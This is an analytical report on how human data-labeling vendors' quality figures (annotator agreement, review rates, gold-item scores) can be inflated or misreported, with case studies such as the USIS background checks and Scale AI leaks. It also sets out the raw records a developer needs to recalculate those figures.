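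### Letting one annotator see another's answer

Suppose annotator 2 can see annotator 1's answers and copies them on a random 40% of items. If they match on 72% of the remaining items, agreement is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.72, or 83.2%, and kappa is 0.66. The copying removes 40% of the disagreements, which raises agreement as much as adjudicating 112 of them would. But the vendor's records look better than they do after adjudication, because annotator 2 really submitted the copied answers, so recalculating agreement from the raw labels still gives 83.2%.

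The vendor may not have intended any of this. Some labeling tools might show earlier answers by default, or a manager might ask the second person to "check" the first person's work and then count the result as a second label. In either case the second person is reviewing an existing answer, and reviewers tend to accept the answer they are shown.

Event logs can help if they record who opened which answer, or if they show annotator 2 spending a few seconds on some items and several minutes on others of the same length. Written reasons, such as those NVIDIA required, also help, because a copier has to copy the reason as well or make one up. The clearest sign comes from having a third person label the same items without seeing anyone's answers. That person should match annotators 1 and 2 about 72% of the time each. If those two match each other 83% of the time, the difference could come from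 copying or from training that only the two of them received.

### Pooling groups

An overall figure can be correct even when annotators agree much less often on one part of the work. Suppose one subject accounts for 40 of the 1,000 comparisons, and the annotators match on only 16 of them, or 40%. On the other 960 they match 704 times, or 73.3%. The total is still 720 matches, so the report gives 72%. With only 40 items, the 40% is uncertain, and the true rate could be from about 26% to 55%, but even 55% is far below the 73.3% on the other items.

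Most people average everything together without thinking about it, which can hide differences between vendors. Wang and colleagues published a breakdown for the 2025 dataset, where the overall weighted kappa was 0.890. It was 0.894 to 0.897 for the three groups of questions that Scale AI's annotators handled, and 0.857 for those that Translated's handled. That gap is small, but Translated's annotators also gave more hedged answers, while Scale AI's more often chose a firm winner. The researchers suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual questions were easier.

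Pooling can hide a weak group, and it can also produce a kappa higher than that of any group in the pool. For example, two annotators might label 500 items without reading them, each choosing A 90% of the time and B the rest. If they both choose A on 405 items and both choose B on 5, they agree on 82% of items. Chance agreement is also 82%, so kappa is 0. On another 500 items, they each choose B 90% of the time, again without reading, and kappa is again 0. When the two sets are pooled, the annotators still agree on 82% of items, but each has now chosen A and B equally often. Chance agreement therefore falls to 50%, and kappa rises to 0.64.

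This could happen in a safety dataset if one file contained mostly harmful requests and another mostly harmless ones, and annotators noticed which one they were labeling. The developer can catch it only by calculating kappa for each file separately, which requires knowing which file each item came from.

### Annotators who consult the same AI model

If two annotators paste a comparison into the same chatbot and submit its choice, their answers will usually match, even though neither has judged the comparison or seen the other's work. Their managers may not know. NVIDIA let annotators on its 2025 dataset search the internet but prohibited AI tools, and a ban like that is hard to enforce on people working from home.

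When labelers use chatbots, their agreement may be inflated even if they use different ones. Jin and colleagues had three doctoral students and six models from different companies judge the same 300 comparisons. Pairs of students agreed on 77% to 80% of items, while pairs of models agreed on 90% to 96%, averaging about 93%. The students could also call a tie, which may explain some of the gap. Jin and colleagues see these results as a sign that models label reliably. They may well be right about many items, since one student matched one of the models 90% of the time, more often than any two students matched each other. But a developer that pays for human preferences and receives two sets of chatbot preferences learns little about people, and the high agreement figure will make the data look better than usual.

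Some vendors show annotators AI suggestions to save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect with 410 annotators, who assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations, with five people tagging each excerpt. Only 8% of the tags that GPT-4 would have suggested were applied by all five people when they saw no suggestions. That rose to 38% when the tool highlighted those tags in advance. People who saw suggestions felt more confident, but they were no faster and did no better on questions testing their understanding of the task. The paper warns that giving several annotators the same suggestions "inherently increases" measures of agreement.

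The suggestions also changed which tags people chose. Annotators applied the tag for basing a vaccine decision on data to 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them. A compromised vendor that controlled the suggestions could therefore push labels in the direction it wanted while improving its agreement figure. One remedy is to show annotators the model's output only after they have recorded their own judgment, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did when labelling text in several languages.

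How many annotators use AI without permission is hard to say, because the recent measurements come mostly from surveys and writing tasks:

- Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in July and August 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk of using AI, mainly because of how they copied and pasted text. They had no way to confirm who really had.
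- Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers, and about a third of the 44 named strong similarity between different workers as a sign.
- Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, found that 45% of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted text, which is an upper limit on AI use there. After they added several barriers, a few participants who had passed every check still gave identical nonsensical answers.
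- *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compared seven survey studies and found significantly more AI-generated answers in those from after 2022.

None of these studies looked at a vendor's managed workforce, and choosing between A and B takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so annotators may be less tempted to use a chatbot. The two rates from Xu and Malkin still show how much the effect on agreement depends on how often annotators consult one. Suppose the chatbot matches an unaided annotator 72% of the time, and two people who consult it match 95% of the time. If each annotator consults it on a random 8% of items, both do so on fewer than 1% of items, and agreement rises only from 72% to 72.1%. If each consults it on 83.7% of items, agreement rises to 88%.

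Speed is a poor indicator of who is using AI to answer. Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-generated answers, 28 named unusually fast work as a sign. Yet the people Xu and Malkin suspected took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. Software that detects AI-written prose doesn't help either when the answer is a single click.

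Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a test for this kind of answer in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The developer asks a chatbot to label the same items, groups the items by the chatbot's answer, and checks whether annotators still agree beyond chance within each group. The pooling example shows why this works. If the chatbot picks A on the first 500 items and B on the other 500, two annotators who each submit its choice nine times out of ten will produce the same counts as before, with a kappa of 0.64 overall and 0 within each group. People who had read the responses would notice things that the chatbot missed, so some agreement would remain within the groups.

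The method gives an annotator a point for matching a colleague on the same item. It takes a point away if the annotator's answer matches the colleague's answer to a different item on which the chatbot made the same choice. Someone who only copies the chatbot gains and loses points equally often, so their score ends up near zero.

Zhang and colleagues tested this method on two sets of subjective labels, using simulated cheating and five commonly used models. It worked well when annotators copied the chatbot on some items and judged the rest themselves. The method depends on the developer using a chatbot whose answers resemble those the annotators consulted, because otherwise some of the copied agreement remains and looks like human judgment. It is also weaker against annotators who first form an opinion and then decide item by item whether to replace it with the chatbot's. The researchers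 say that detecting this may require checking many items against known answers.

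## How can review rates and gold-item scores be misreported?

A developer with two annotators' raw labels can recalculate agreement. A review rate is harder to check because a label that a reviewer read carefully looks the same as one that nobody opened. Gold-item scores are simple to calculate, but the vendor usually decides which annotators, items and attempts to count.

### What "10% reviewed" can mean

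Suppose a vendor delivers 10,000 comparisons and reports that it reviewed 10% of them. In this invented case, 1,000 items carry a mark of approval, and the event log shows how much work lies behind the marks:

| What counts as a review | Items | Review rate |
|---|---|---|
| The item carries an approval mark | 1,000 | 10% |
| A reviewer opened it | 700 | 7% |
| A reviewer had it open long enough to read both answers | 400 | 4% |
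| A reviewer labelled it again without seeing the first label | 100 | 1% |

A report that gives only "10% reviewed" is consistent with every row. Relabeling the item is the strongest check, but it costs about as much as the original labeling.

Approving labels takes little effort. In Encord's labeling software, a reviewer can select many labels and approve them with one key, or approve everything in an image with one button. That makes sense for images, where a glance may show that all the boxes are in the right place. But if a reviewer approves 50 written comparisons together, the approvals alone don't show whether the reviewer read them. Encord also lets programmers approve a review task with a command, so an approval doesn't always mean that a person was involved.

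A vendor can overstate its review rate by accident. HumanSignal's *Troubleshooting review workflows and reviewer assignments*, a help page for Label Studio, describes projects in which reviewers see only the tasks assigned to them. If nobody assigns any, finished tasks go straight to "Done" without a review. A manager who takes "Done" to mean "reviewed" would report a review rate of 100% when the true rate is zero.

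The review rate also depends on whether the vendor counts tasks or labels. According to HumanSignal, under one Label Studio setting, a task with several annotators' labels counts as reviewed once a reviewer accepts one of them. If three people label each of 1,000 tasks and the reviewer reads one label per task, the vendor has reviewed 100% of tasks but only 33% of labels.

### Choosing the sample and counting the results

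Reviews also produce an acceptance rate, which depends heavily on which items reviewers see. The 1,000 double-labelled comparisons from earlier had 720 matches and 280 disagreements. If a reviewer would accept annotator 1's label on 95% of the matches and half of the disagreements, a random sample would give an acceptance rate of about 82%. Reviewing only the matches would raise it to 95%, and reviewing only the disagreements would lower it to 50%.

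Label Studio lets a project review different shares of its high-agreement and low-agreement tasks. A team that wants to catch mistakes would review more of the low-agreement tasks, which makes its acceptance rate lower than it would be for the whole batch. A vendor that wants a high acceptance rate could review more of the high-agreement tasks instead, and the developer would see the same review rate in both cases.

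A vendor can also draw random samples until it gets a good one. If 10% of labels are wrong, a sample of 50 will contain two or fewer errors about 11% of the time. A vendor that draws five samples and reports the best has about a 45% chance of finding one that good. The results reported for that sample are accurate, so only a record of the other four would reveal the selection. An honest manager might do something similar after deciding the first sample was "unrepresentative".

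Corrections can disappear from the acceptance rate too. Label Studio's formula for an annotator's acceptance score is:

acceptance score = (accepted + fixed and then accepted) / reviewed

If reviewers accept 600 labels as they stand, fix 300 and reject 100, the score is 90%, although 40% of the labels needed changing. The score also uses only the latest verdict on each label. If annotators redo the 100 rejected labels and reviewers accept the new versions, the score rises to 100%. That reasonably describes the finished batch, but a developer might read it as the share of labels that were right the first time.

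### Reviewers who check their own work

A review is worth less if the reviewer made the decision under review. According to documentation from the vendor iMerit, a task sent back to the same review stage goes to the same reviewer. This saves time because that person already knows the task, but a report that counted two reviews would count one person's opinion twice. In Encord's software, labels that a reviewer adds while editing generally count as approved immediately. Encord recommends a stricter setting that lets reviewers reopen them.

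A log that names both the annotator and the reviewer can show when people review their own labels, unless they use two accounts. Even when the reviewer is a different person, the review isn't independent if both people answer to the same manager. A compromised vendor could tell its reviewers to approve altered labels and then truthfully report that a second person had read every item.

### Gold-item scores

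Vendors can raise a gold-item score by leaving out the annotators who did badly. If 20 annotators each answer 50 gold items, and 15 get 90% right while five get 50%, the overall score is 80%. Dismissing the five and leaving out their answers raises the score to 90%.

The 90% figure accurately describes the annotators who remain, but the five who were removed may already have labelled a quarter of the batch. Label Studio can stop an annotator who fails from starting new work, but that doesn't replace the labels they already submitted. The 90% describes the delivered data only if someone else redid those items.

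Removing low scorers raises the average gold-item score even when all the annotators are equally good. If each would get 75% of gold items right in the long run, but answers only ten, about 22% of them will get fewer than seven right by chance. If the vendor drops those annotators, the rest will average about 81%. On new gold items, they would average about 75% again.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. CVAT's *Automated QA, Review & Honeypots* describes a feature that scores a job against gold items as soon as the annotator finishes it. The number of times each job can be scored is limited, and CVAT suggests starting with a limit of three. This gives honest annotators quick feedback, but it also gives guessers more chances. If a job contains five gold comparisons and an annotator needs four correct answers to pass, someone who guesses has a 19% chance of passing on one attempt and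 a 46% chance of passing at least once in three. The labeling tool Potato is stricter, because blocked annotators can't lift the block by answering again, and Potato keeps the record of failures even after a restart.

Managers can change the gold items after annotators have answered them. CVAT recommends choosing the items at random, but it also lets managers exclude them later, one at a time or in bulk, which is useful if an item's official answer turns out to be wrong. If annotators average 78% on 50 gold items, and a manager removes eight on which they averaged 30%, the score rises to 87%. HumanSignal's *Review annotations in Label Studio* explains that managers can also change the official answer by clicking a star beside any annotator's answer. A manager who stars an answer after seeing it gives that annotator full marks on the item.

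CVAT warns that annotators may also learn to recognise gold items, especially if there are few of them and feedback is immediate. In its example, a project has 100 images in five jobs, and each job contains two hidden gold images from a pool of three. An annotator who did all five jobs would see each gold image about three times. At a compromised vendor, a manager with the list of gold items could tell annotators which items to answer carefully, so they wouldn't need to recognise them. The score would be accurate, but it wouldn't detect altered labels elsewhere.

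Exporting the data can also remove the annotators' answers that the gold-item score is based on. When a vendor exports a whole task with hidden gold items from CVAT, the software replaces annotators' answers to those items with the official answers. Exporting individual jobs keeps the annotators' answers, but the vendor may not do so unless the developer asks.

### The USIS background checks

The closest documented parallel to a labeling vendor's false review rate comes from background checks on US government workers. US Investigations Services (USIS) carried out these checks for the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal agency responsible for more than 95% of the government's background investigations. Most of the public detail comes from the Justice Department's *United States' Complaint* (2014), which presents one side of a lawsuit that ended without a ruling on liability.

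The contracts required USIS to review every investigator's report before delivery. A case could include several reports, because investigators in different places each wrote their own. When a reviewer was satisfied with a report, they marked it "Review Complete" in OPM's computer system. Once every report in a case had the mark, the system released the case and OPM paid most of the fee, which ranged from $95 to $2,500.

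According to the complaint, USIS staff put this mark on unreviewed reports from at least March 2008 to at least September 2012, a practice they called "dumping" or "flushing". They first marked reports by hand, then used a program called Blue Zone, which could mark and release large numbers at once. A team leader in western Pennsylvania did most of the dumping, at first only with reports left unreviewed at the end of the day. Staff ranked reports from 1 to 6 by risk and dumped the simplest first. The complaint alleges that senior executives directed the practice to meet revenue goals, and that the chief financial officer worked out how many cases staff needed to review or dump.

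The government counted at least 665,000 USIS investigations, about 40% of the company's work in those years, in which at least one report had no review. The share of unreviewed reports could be lower, because other reports in the same cases may have had proper reviews. OPM also paid USIS $11.7 million in bonuses for 2008 to 2010, based on timeliness, quality and management.

USIS had a second contract to do the final review of many completed cases, including its own. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Results of the OIG's Special Review of OPM's Quality Assessment* (2015) reports 103,369 fieldwork-intensive cases that USIS allegedly dumped and then closed itself. The complaint alleges that staff used what they learned from the second contract to predict which types of case federal employees were likely to check, and avoided dumping those.

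The complaint also describes other concealment. Dumping stopped while OPM auditors were on site in September 2011, and the chief financial officer wrote in early October that most of the September shortfall should "flush" that month. OPM returned the team leader's cases as defective unusually often, so managers told staff not to record them as deficient in a log that OPM could audit. One employee wrote that they had changed earlier entries too.

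In April 2011, OPM analysed one week of February data from its own system and found signs of the practice. A few USIS employees had released far more cases than other reviewers, and many reports were marked "Review Complete" though no USIS reviewer had opened them. OPM wrote to the company, and a vice president replied two weeks later that USIS reviewed every report and that software problems explained the data. According to the complaint, that reply was false and the dumping continued for at least another 17 months.

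USIS told the Center for Public Integrity that the alleged conduct was contrary to its values and involved "a small group of individuals". It said it had appointed new leaders, strengthened oversight and cooperated with the investigation. In August 2015 USIS and its parent company, both by then in bankruptcy, agreed to give up at least $30 million that they said OPM owed them. The Justice Department said the claims were only allegations, and Washington Technology's *$30M settlement brings close to USIS saga* (2015) reported that USIS admitted no guilt. But OPM's Inspector General wrote that its own investigation had "determined" that USIS failed to perform required reviews, a finding that no court tested.

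Most of the work was acceptable despite the missing reviews. OPM rechecked 1,100 of the 103,369 cases and judged 90.7% complete or properly explained, 6.1% incomplete but usable, and 3.2% unacceptable. The Inspector General then examined 120 of the 1,100 and found 21 that OPM had wrongly accepted. That 18% can't be applied to all the cases, because the Inspector General had deliberately added ten from the categories OPM itself had judged deficient. A false review rate is therefore poor evidence that the underlying work is wrong, but it means the client did not get reviews it had paid for.

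### Which records expose a false review

OPM's suspicions were based on records of who had released each report and whether anyone had opened it. But the fact that a file was opened is weak evidence that someone reviewed it. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Investigative Services' Case Review Process over Background Investigations* (2014) points out that the system logged an opening even when someone was only looking something up. A record of how long each file stayed open would have been more useful.

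Reviewer names and times can reveal abnormally fast reviewing. The same audit, which covered cases closed from October 2012 to August 2013, found that one USIS reviewer completed 15,152 case reviews in a month, or one every 42 seconds for someone working 176 hours that month. The auditors called the pace abnormal, though they accepted that a reviewer might sign off on cases in bulk.

Software made some of the false marks. In a sample of 328 cases from USIS and two other contractors, the auditors found 17 reports that nobody had reviewed before delivery. OPM's system had released 15 of them automatically, because it marked any report "Review Complete" after 30 days in the queue. A log that recorded whether a person or software made each mark would have separated those 15 reports from the rest.

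Changes made during review are useful evidence too. If reviewers normally correct 5% of the reports they read, there is less than a 1% chance that 100 in a row would need no correction. Such a run may mean that the work was unusually good or that the reviewer wasn't reading it.

OPM could study these records because USIS worked in OPM's system, whereas many labeling vendors control the tool and its log. Labelbox, for example, automatically records what happens to each item after labeling, but only administrators can see that log. A developer that wants these records needs to ask for them before work starts, because the vendor may not keep them otherwise. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Review of Questionable Background Investigations* (2018) examined 76 USIS investigations of tax agency staff and found that 75 lacked documents to support work that USIS had listed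 as complete. OPM said its rules at the time had not required investigators to keep those documents.

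## Is there evidence that labeling vendors have misreported quality?

As of December 2026, no public case shows a labeling vendor giving an AI developer a quality figure the vendor knew was false. Lawsuits against vendors concern other matters. Leaks and worker testimony describe careless and dishonest labeling at vendors, but don't show what the vendors told their clients. The lack of public cases may mean that falsified reports are rare, or only that they are rarely exposed.

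### What the lawsuits are about

Workers, rivals and privacy groups have all taken legal action against the larger vendors, mostly over employment, privacy and trade secrets:

- In May 2025 annotators sued Surge AI for treating them as independent contractors instead of employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025).
- In September 2025 Scale AI sued Mercor, a competitor that recruits experts to train AI models, and a former Scale executive who had joined it. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) describes a dispute over more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies about a large customer.
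- By April 2026 Mercor faced at least seven class actions over a data breach. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* lists screenshots of contractors' computers among the exposed material.
- In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe about how Scale AI's Outlier platform monitors its workers. Scale rejected them, and regulators have not established any wrongdoing, as reported by Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*.

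Two investor lawsuits are more relevant because they concern companies' claims about themselves. Law360 (2024) describes a suit against the data company Innodata, whose shares fell by more than 30% after a research firm called its AI technology "smoke and mirrors". In December 2025, the outsourcing company TaskUs agreed to pay $17.5 million to investors who had accused it of hiding a rise in resignations and pressing new hires to post reviews on Glassdoor, a site where staff rate their employers. The settlement does not establish that the accusations were true. Nearshore Americas' *Metrics Manipulation* concludes from the court's remarks that a rating can mislead without being false. An agreement figure calculated from selected items can mislead in the same way.

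Both cases involved claims made to investors, not label quality. Thousands of people could read those claims, and an outside research firm could scrutinize them, whereas usually only the client reads a quality report.

### Why a case might stay hidden

A falsified report becomes public only if the client notices that the figure is wrong, finds evidence that the vendor knew, and tells someone. A client that receives only final labels probably won't notice. Even a client with that evidence may prefer a refund to a lawsuit, because suing would reveal that it had trained a model on bad data. Lambert describes customers who had to threaten legal or financial action to get what they had paid for, which suggests that such disputes usually end in private.

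Workers can't easily supply the missing evidence. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) withholds the names of several contractors because they did not have permission to speak to the press. Most annotators also never see the report that goes to the client. They can describe their working conditions, and *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a collection of testimony from US data workers by the Communications Workers of America, has sections on unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training. But only the few managers and analysts who prepare the report could say whether someone changed a figure.

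A lack of public cases proves little about whether vendors have misreported quality. In a hypothetical example where clients detect one in ten false reports and one in twenty detected cases becomes public, there is about a 61% chance that 100 false reports would produce no public case.

Misreporting is more likely to be exposed when a government gets involved. The case against USIS over its background checks began in 2011, when a former manager sued under a law that lets people sue on the government's behalf. The government later joined the suit. US prosecutors brought the case against people at the survey company Op4G. In August 2026 South Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection published a report on the government's AI training data programme. The science ministry had spent more than 1.6 trillion won on the programme, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI training-data push marred by duplication,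 quality gaps, audit finds* (2026). The auditors found low-quality and duplicated datasets, some with essential data missing, and a lack of third-party verification, according to the summary in OECD's *Audit Reveals Poor Quality and Management* (2026). These findings show weak checking rather than falsified reports. Private developers have no equivalent body that can inspect a vendor's work and publish the results.

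### Scale AI's work for Google

In June 2025, the business magazine Inc. published the most detailed account of poor work inside a vendor, after obtaining internal Scale AI documents. The documents concerned Bulba Experts, a project that called for specialists in the relevant fields. Bulba was a code name for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. According to Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, the documents describe contributors flooding the project with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, a term that covered gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by ChatGPT.

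Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers got paid anyway, and that some of those Scale removed came back by disguising their location. A former manager who reviewed and approved contributors' work said there were too few people to track the spammers down. The manager said the team that assigned workers once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group, and that they spammed every task. Scale told supervisors in its guidance to check entries with ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect ChatGPT's writing.

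Scale spokesperson Joe Osborne said the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes an Inc. passage that leaves open whether the spam ever affected Google's data.

The contractors' story and Scale's reply could both be mostly true. Suppose 20% of submissions were spam and the safeguards caught 90% of it. Of every 100 submissions, 80 good ones and two spam ones would reach the client, so about 2.4% of the delivery would be spam. The contractors would have seen much more spam than the client received, and an honest quality report on the delivered batch could look good. Showing that Scale falsified a report would require the report itself, the labels it described and evidence that its author knew about spam the figures left out. The published accounts contain none of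 these.

They come closest to a false statement on the subject of qualifications. The former manager said that clients required certain degrees and that nobody verified whether contributors had them. If Scale told Google that its contributors were qualified, it did so without checking, at least on this project, but the manager did not say what Google was told. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, on the researcher Antonio Casilli's site casilli.fr, alleges more directly that Scale marketed programmes as staffed by experts while hiring in bulk without proper vetting. It also cites an investigation by the news organisation Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly educated recruits sat idle for months while lower-paid people did the work. The site calls those recruits window dressing to attract venture capital, so investors as well as clients were allegedly misled.

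In another leak, in 2025, Business Insider found 85 Scale AI documents that anyone with the link could open, some of them marked confidential. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that they covered work for Google, Meta and xAI. Business Insider also described records that listed workers as "high quality" or as suspected of "cheating". A client who had such a list, and knew which annotator produced each label, could check the vendor's quality reports by counting how many delivered labels came from people the vendor itself suspected. These ratings are opinions and a few may be unfair, but a batch in which a tenth of the labels came from suspected cheats would need an explanation, whatever its agreement figure.

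Clients sometimes judge the quality of a vendor's data for themselves. Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI in 2025, yet several people told TechCrunch that researchers in one of Meta's AI groups considered Scale's data low quality and preferred working with Surge and Mercor. Villpress' reprint of the story, *Cracks are forming in Meta’s partnership with Scale AI*, describes dissatisfaction with the data but no complaint about false figures.

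### Contractors who used AI on OpenAI's projects

The September 2026 reports by the news site 404 Media are about a different problem, annotators who deceive the vendor. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors who read real ChatGPT users' prompts, summarise what each user wants, then rate and criticise several possible responses. The contractors are not allowed to use AI because OpenAI wants human judgment from them.

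Some contractors on OpenAI projects have used AI in their work. Cox spoke to three contractors on these projects, two of whom worked for Mercor. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". A contractor who admitted using AI shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Some of these projects have more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document, but Cox doesn't say how many were dismissed, so the share of affected labels is unknown.

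The instructions for reviewers, who check other contractors' work, show how hard it is to detect AI use. They ban GPTZero and every other AI detector as unreliable, only a couple of years after Scale's supervisors were relying on a similar tool. Reviewers have to judge the overall pattern, looking for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. They must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, because that would help people hide their AI use. A figure for "AI-written items removed" from such a project would therefore depend on many reviewers' impressions, and it could be badly wrong even if everyone involved was honest.

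Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts prohibit the use of AI models, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that when it confirms a case, "we immediately remove them from the project". In that statement, Mercor did not say what happens to the labels those workers had already submitted, which matter more to the model than the removal does. As with annotators removed for low gold-item scores, the quality figures for the remaining workers describe the delivered data only if someone discards or redoes the removed workers' labels.

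A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described deliberate sabotage. This person sometimes chose at random and sometimes picked the worst response on purpose, and doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters. Such sabotage would barely change the overall agreement figure. At the vendor in the earlier example, annotators match 72% of the time when choosing between two responses. Someone who always reversed their honest choice would match a colleague only 28% of the time. But if 1% of annotators did this and the vendor paired people at random, overall agreement would fall only to about 71.1%. The vendor could identify the saboteur immediately if it calculated each annotator's agreement separately.

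If annotators paste in a chatbot's answers or sabotage the work, the vendor may report a misleading quality figure in good faith, at least until its managers find out.

### How often do honest figures go wrong?

A developer that finds a mistake in a vendor's report needs to know how often people with no reason to cheat make such mistakes. Academic papers offer a rough guide. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation. They rated the quality management in about 30% of the papers as subpar.

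Only 52% of the papers with human annotators reported any agreement figure. Some of the others had people write text instead of labeling it, where agreement often doesn't apply, but many simply left it out. The figures that did appear had familiar faults:

- In ten cases the paper did not clearly name the statistic.
- Several papers reported Cohen's kappa, which compares two annotators, although more than two people had labelled each item.
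- Some gave kappa or alpha as a percentage, which readers can easily mistake for percent agreement.
- Some described values below 0.3 as "reasonable".
- None gave a confidence interval.

When researchers calculated agreement from only part of a dataset, the median sample was 200 items. If the true agreement rate is 72%, a sample of that size can easily give anything from 66% to 78%, so an honest team could miss or beat a 75% target by luck.

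Estimates of the share of wrong labels can be much further off. The creators of TACRED, a dataset for training software to recognise relationships between people and organisations in text, inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. A later team checked the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. Klie and colleagues cite this as a reason to inspect larger samples, but sample size can't explain most of the gap. With 300 randomly chosen items, the estimate would fall within about three percentage points of the truth 95% of the time if the error rate were near 6.7%, and within about five points if it were near 23.9%. The two teams probably disagreed about what counts as an error, but if the first figure had come from a vendor, a developer might well have suspected fraud.

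A larger audit suggests that the gaps persist. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language-technology papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported how annotators were recruited for about 90% of the tasks, but mentioned training for only 19% and released the instructions for 34%. The audit describes agreement values and adjudication as "substantially underreported". Reporting has improved since 2018, though more slowly after 2022. It is worse for tasks where people judge a model's output, the category closest to preference comparisons.

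Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution that a missing detail does not mean that no check was done. Their own work also shows that people can honestly disagree about what counts as a good agreement figure. They describe their human annotators' Krippendorff's alpha of 0.585 before adjudication as decent, but it is poor on the scale Labelbox uses.

Neither audit covers commercial vendors, whose data is mostly private. Papers in leading venues may be more careful than a weekly vendor report, or less careful than a report that a contract specifies in detail. Academics also benefit from good agreement figures, which help papers get published, so a few of these mistakes may not have been entirely innocent.

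Even so, the audits suggest that omitting the agreement figure is only weak evidence of dishonesty. Suppose half of honest reports leave it out and every dishonest one does too. If a developer thought there was a 2% chance that a vendor was dishonest, a missing figure should raise that to only about 4%. In practice, a dishonest vendor has more reason to include a figure than to omit one, which weakens the inference further.

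The direction of the errors is more informative. If honest errors were equally likely to help or hurt the vendor, five independent errors would all favour it only about 3% of the time. But honest errors probably favour the vendor more often than not, because analysts are more likely to look for a bug when a figure is disappointing than when it is pleasing.

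## Which raw data must a vendor deliver so that the figures can be recalculated?

A developer that suspects an agreement figure is wrong has to redo the calculation, and a file of final labels doesn't contain what it needs. Suppose two vendors each have two annotators label the same five comparisons, and a reviewer settles any disagreement:

| Item | Final label | Raw labels at vendor 1 | Raw labels at vendor 2 |
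|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, A | A, B |
| 2 | B | B, B | B, B |
| 3 | A | A, A | B, A |
| 4 | A | A, B | A, B |
| 5 | B | B, B | A, B |

Each vendor delivers only the first two columns, so the developer receives two identical files. Agreement was 80% at vendor 1, where the annotators matched on all five items except the fourth, and 20% at vendor 2, where they matched only on the second. No formula can recover either figure from the final labels, even with 10,000 rows instead of five.

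### The records behind each figure

Each reported figure needs its own set of records:

| Reported figure | Records needed | What could stay hidden without them |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Every raw label with a code for its annotator; the full assignment list | Discarded disagreements; double-labeling of easy items only |
| Agreement after adjudication | Each adjudicated answer, kept beside the raw labels it replaced | Disagreements that a reviewer settled before anyone counted them |
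| Gold-item score | Every attempt at every gold item, including attempts by annotators the vendor later removed; the official answers and any changes to them | Retries, dropped annotators, gold items removed afterwards |
| Review rate | Each review, with the reviewer's code, start and end times, and the answer before and after | Bulk approvals, approvals by software, people reviewing their own work |
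| Acceptance rate | Every verdict, including those a later verdict replaced; every sample drawn | Repeated sampling; corrected labels counted as accepted |

Each annotator has to keep the same code from one batch to the next. Suppose an annotator labels 20 items a week that colleagues also label, and agrees with them 60% of the time when the usual rate is 72%. Chance alone typically moves a rate based on 20 items by about ten percentage points, so one week's data is weak evidence of a problem. Over six weeks and 120 items, chance moves the rate by only about four points, and the 12-point gap becomes clear. If the vendor issues new codes every week, the developer can't combine the six weeks, because the annotator appears as six people with 20 shared items each.

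Each label also needs a timestamp and the version of the instructions the annotator followed. In the running example, agreement on 1,000 double-labelled comparisons was 72%. That figure could combine 65% agreement on 600 items labelled under the first version of the instructions with 82.5% on 400 items labelled under a clearer second version. A developer who knew this would keep the new instructions and perhaps have the earlier items relabelled.

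### Why the assignment list matters most

An assignment list has one line for each answer the vendor planned to collect. Each line records which annotator was assigned which item and what happened to the answer. In the example, the developer ordered 10,000 comparisons with a second label on 1,000 of them, so the list should have 11,000 lines.

Suppose the vendor deletes annotator 2's answers on 140 of the 280 disagreements, then delivers all the remaining raw labels. The developer receives 10,860 labels, with at least one for each item it ordered. It recalculates agreement as 720 / 860, or 83.7%, which matches the vendor's report. Without an assignment list, the developer can't tell the 140 altered items from ordinary single-labelled ones, so it confirms a false figure.

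With the list, the developer can see that 140 planned answers are missing and ask why. If the vendor marked the answers as rejected but kept them, anyone can check that all 140 were disagreements. If the vendor destroyed them, the developer can still calculate that agreement on all 1,000 items was between 72%, if every missing answer was a disagreement, and 86%, if every one was a match. The vendor's 83.7% is only one possible value in that range.

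The list therefore has to include skipped, rejected and deleted answers, as well as second labels that the vendor planned and then cancelled. Some of these gaps will have innocent causes, such as an annotator's shift ending or an item failing to load. Recording a short reason for each gap, with the ID of whoever made the decision, takes the vendor very little work.

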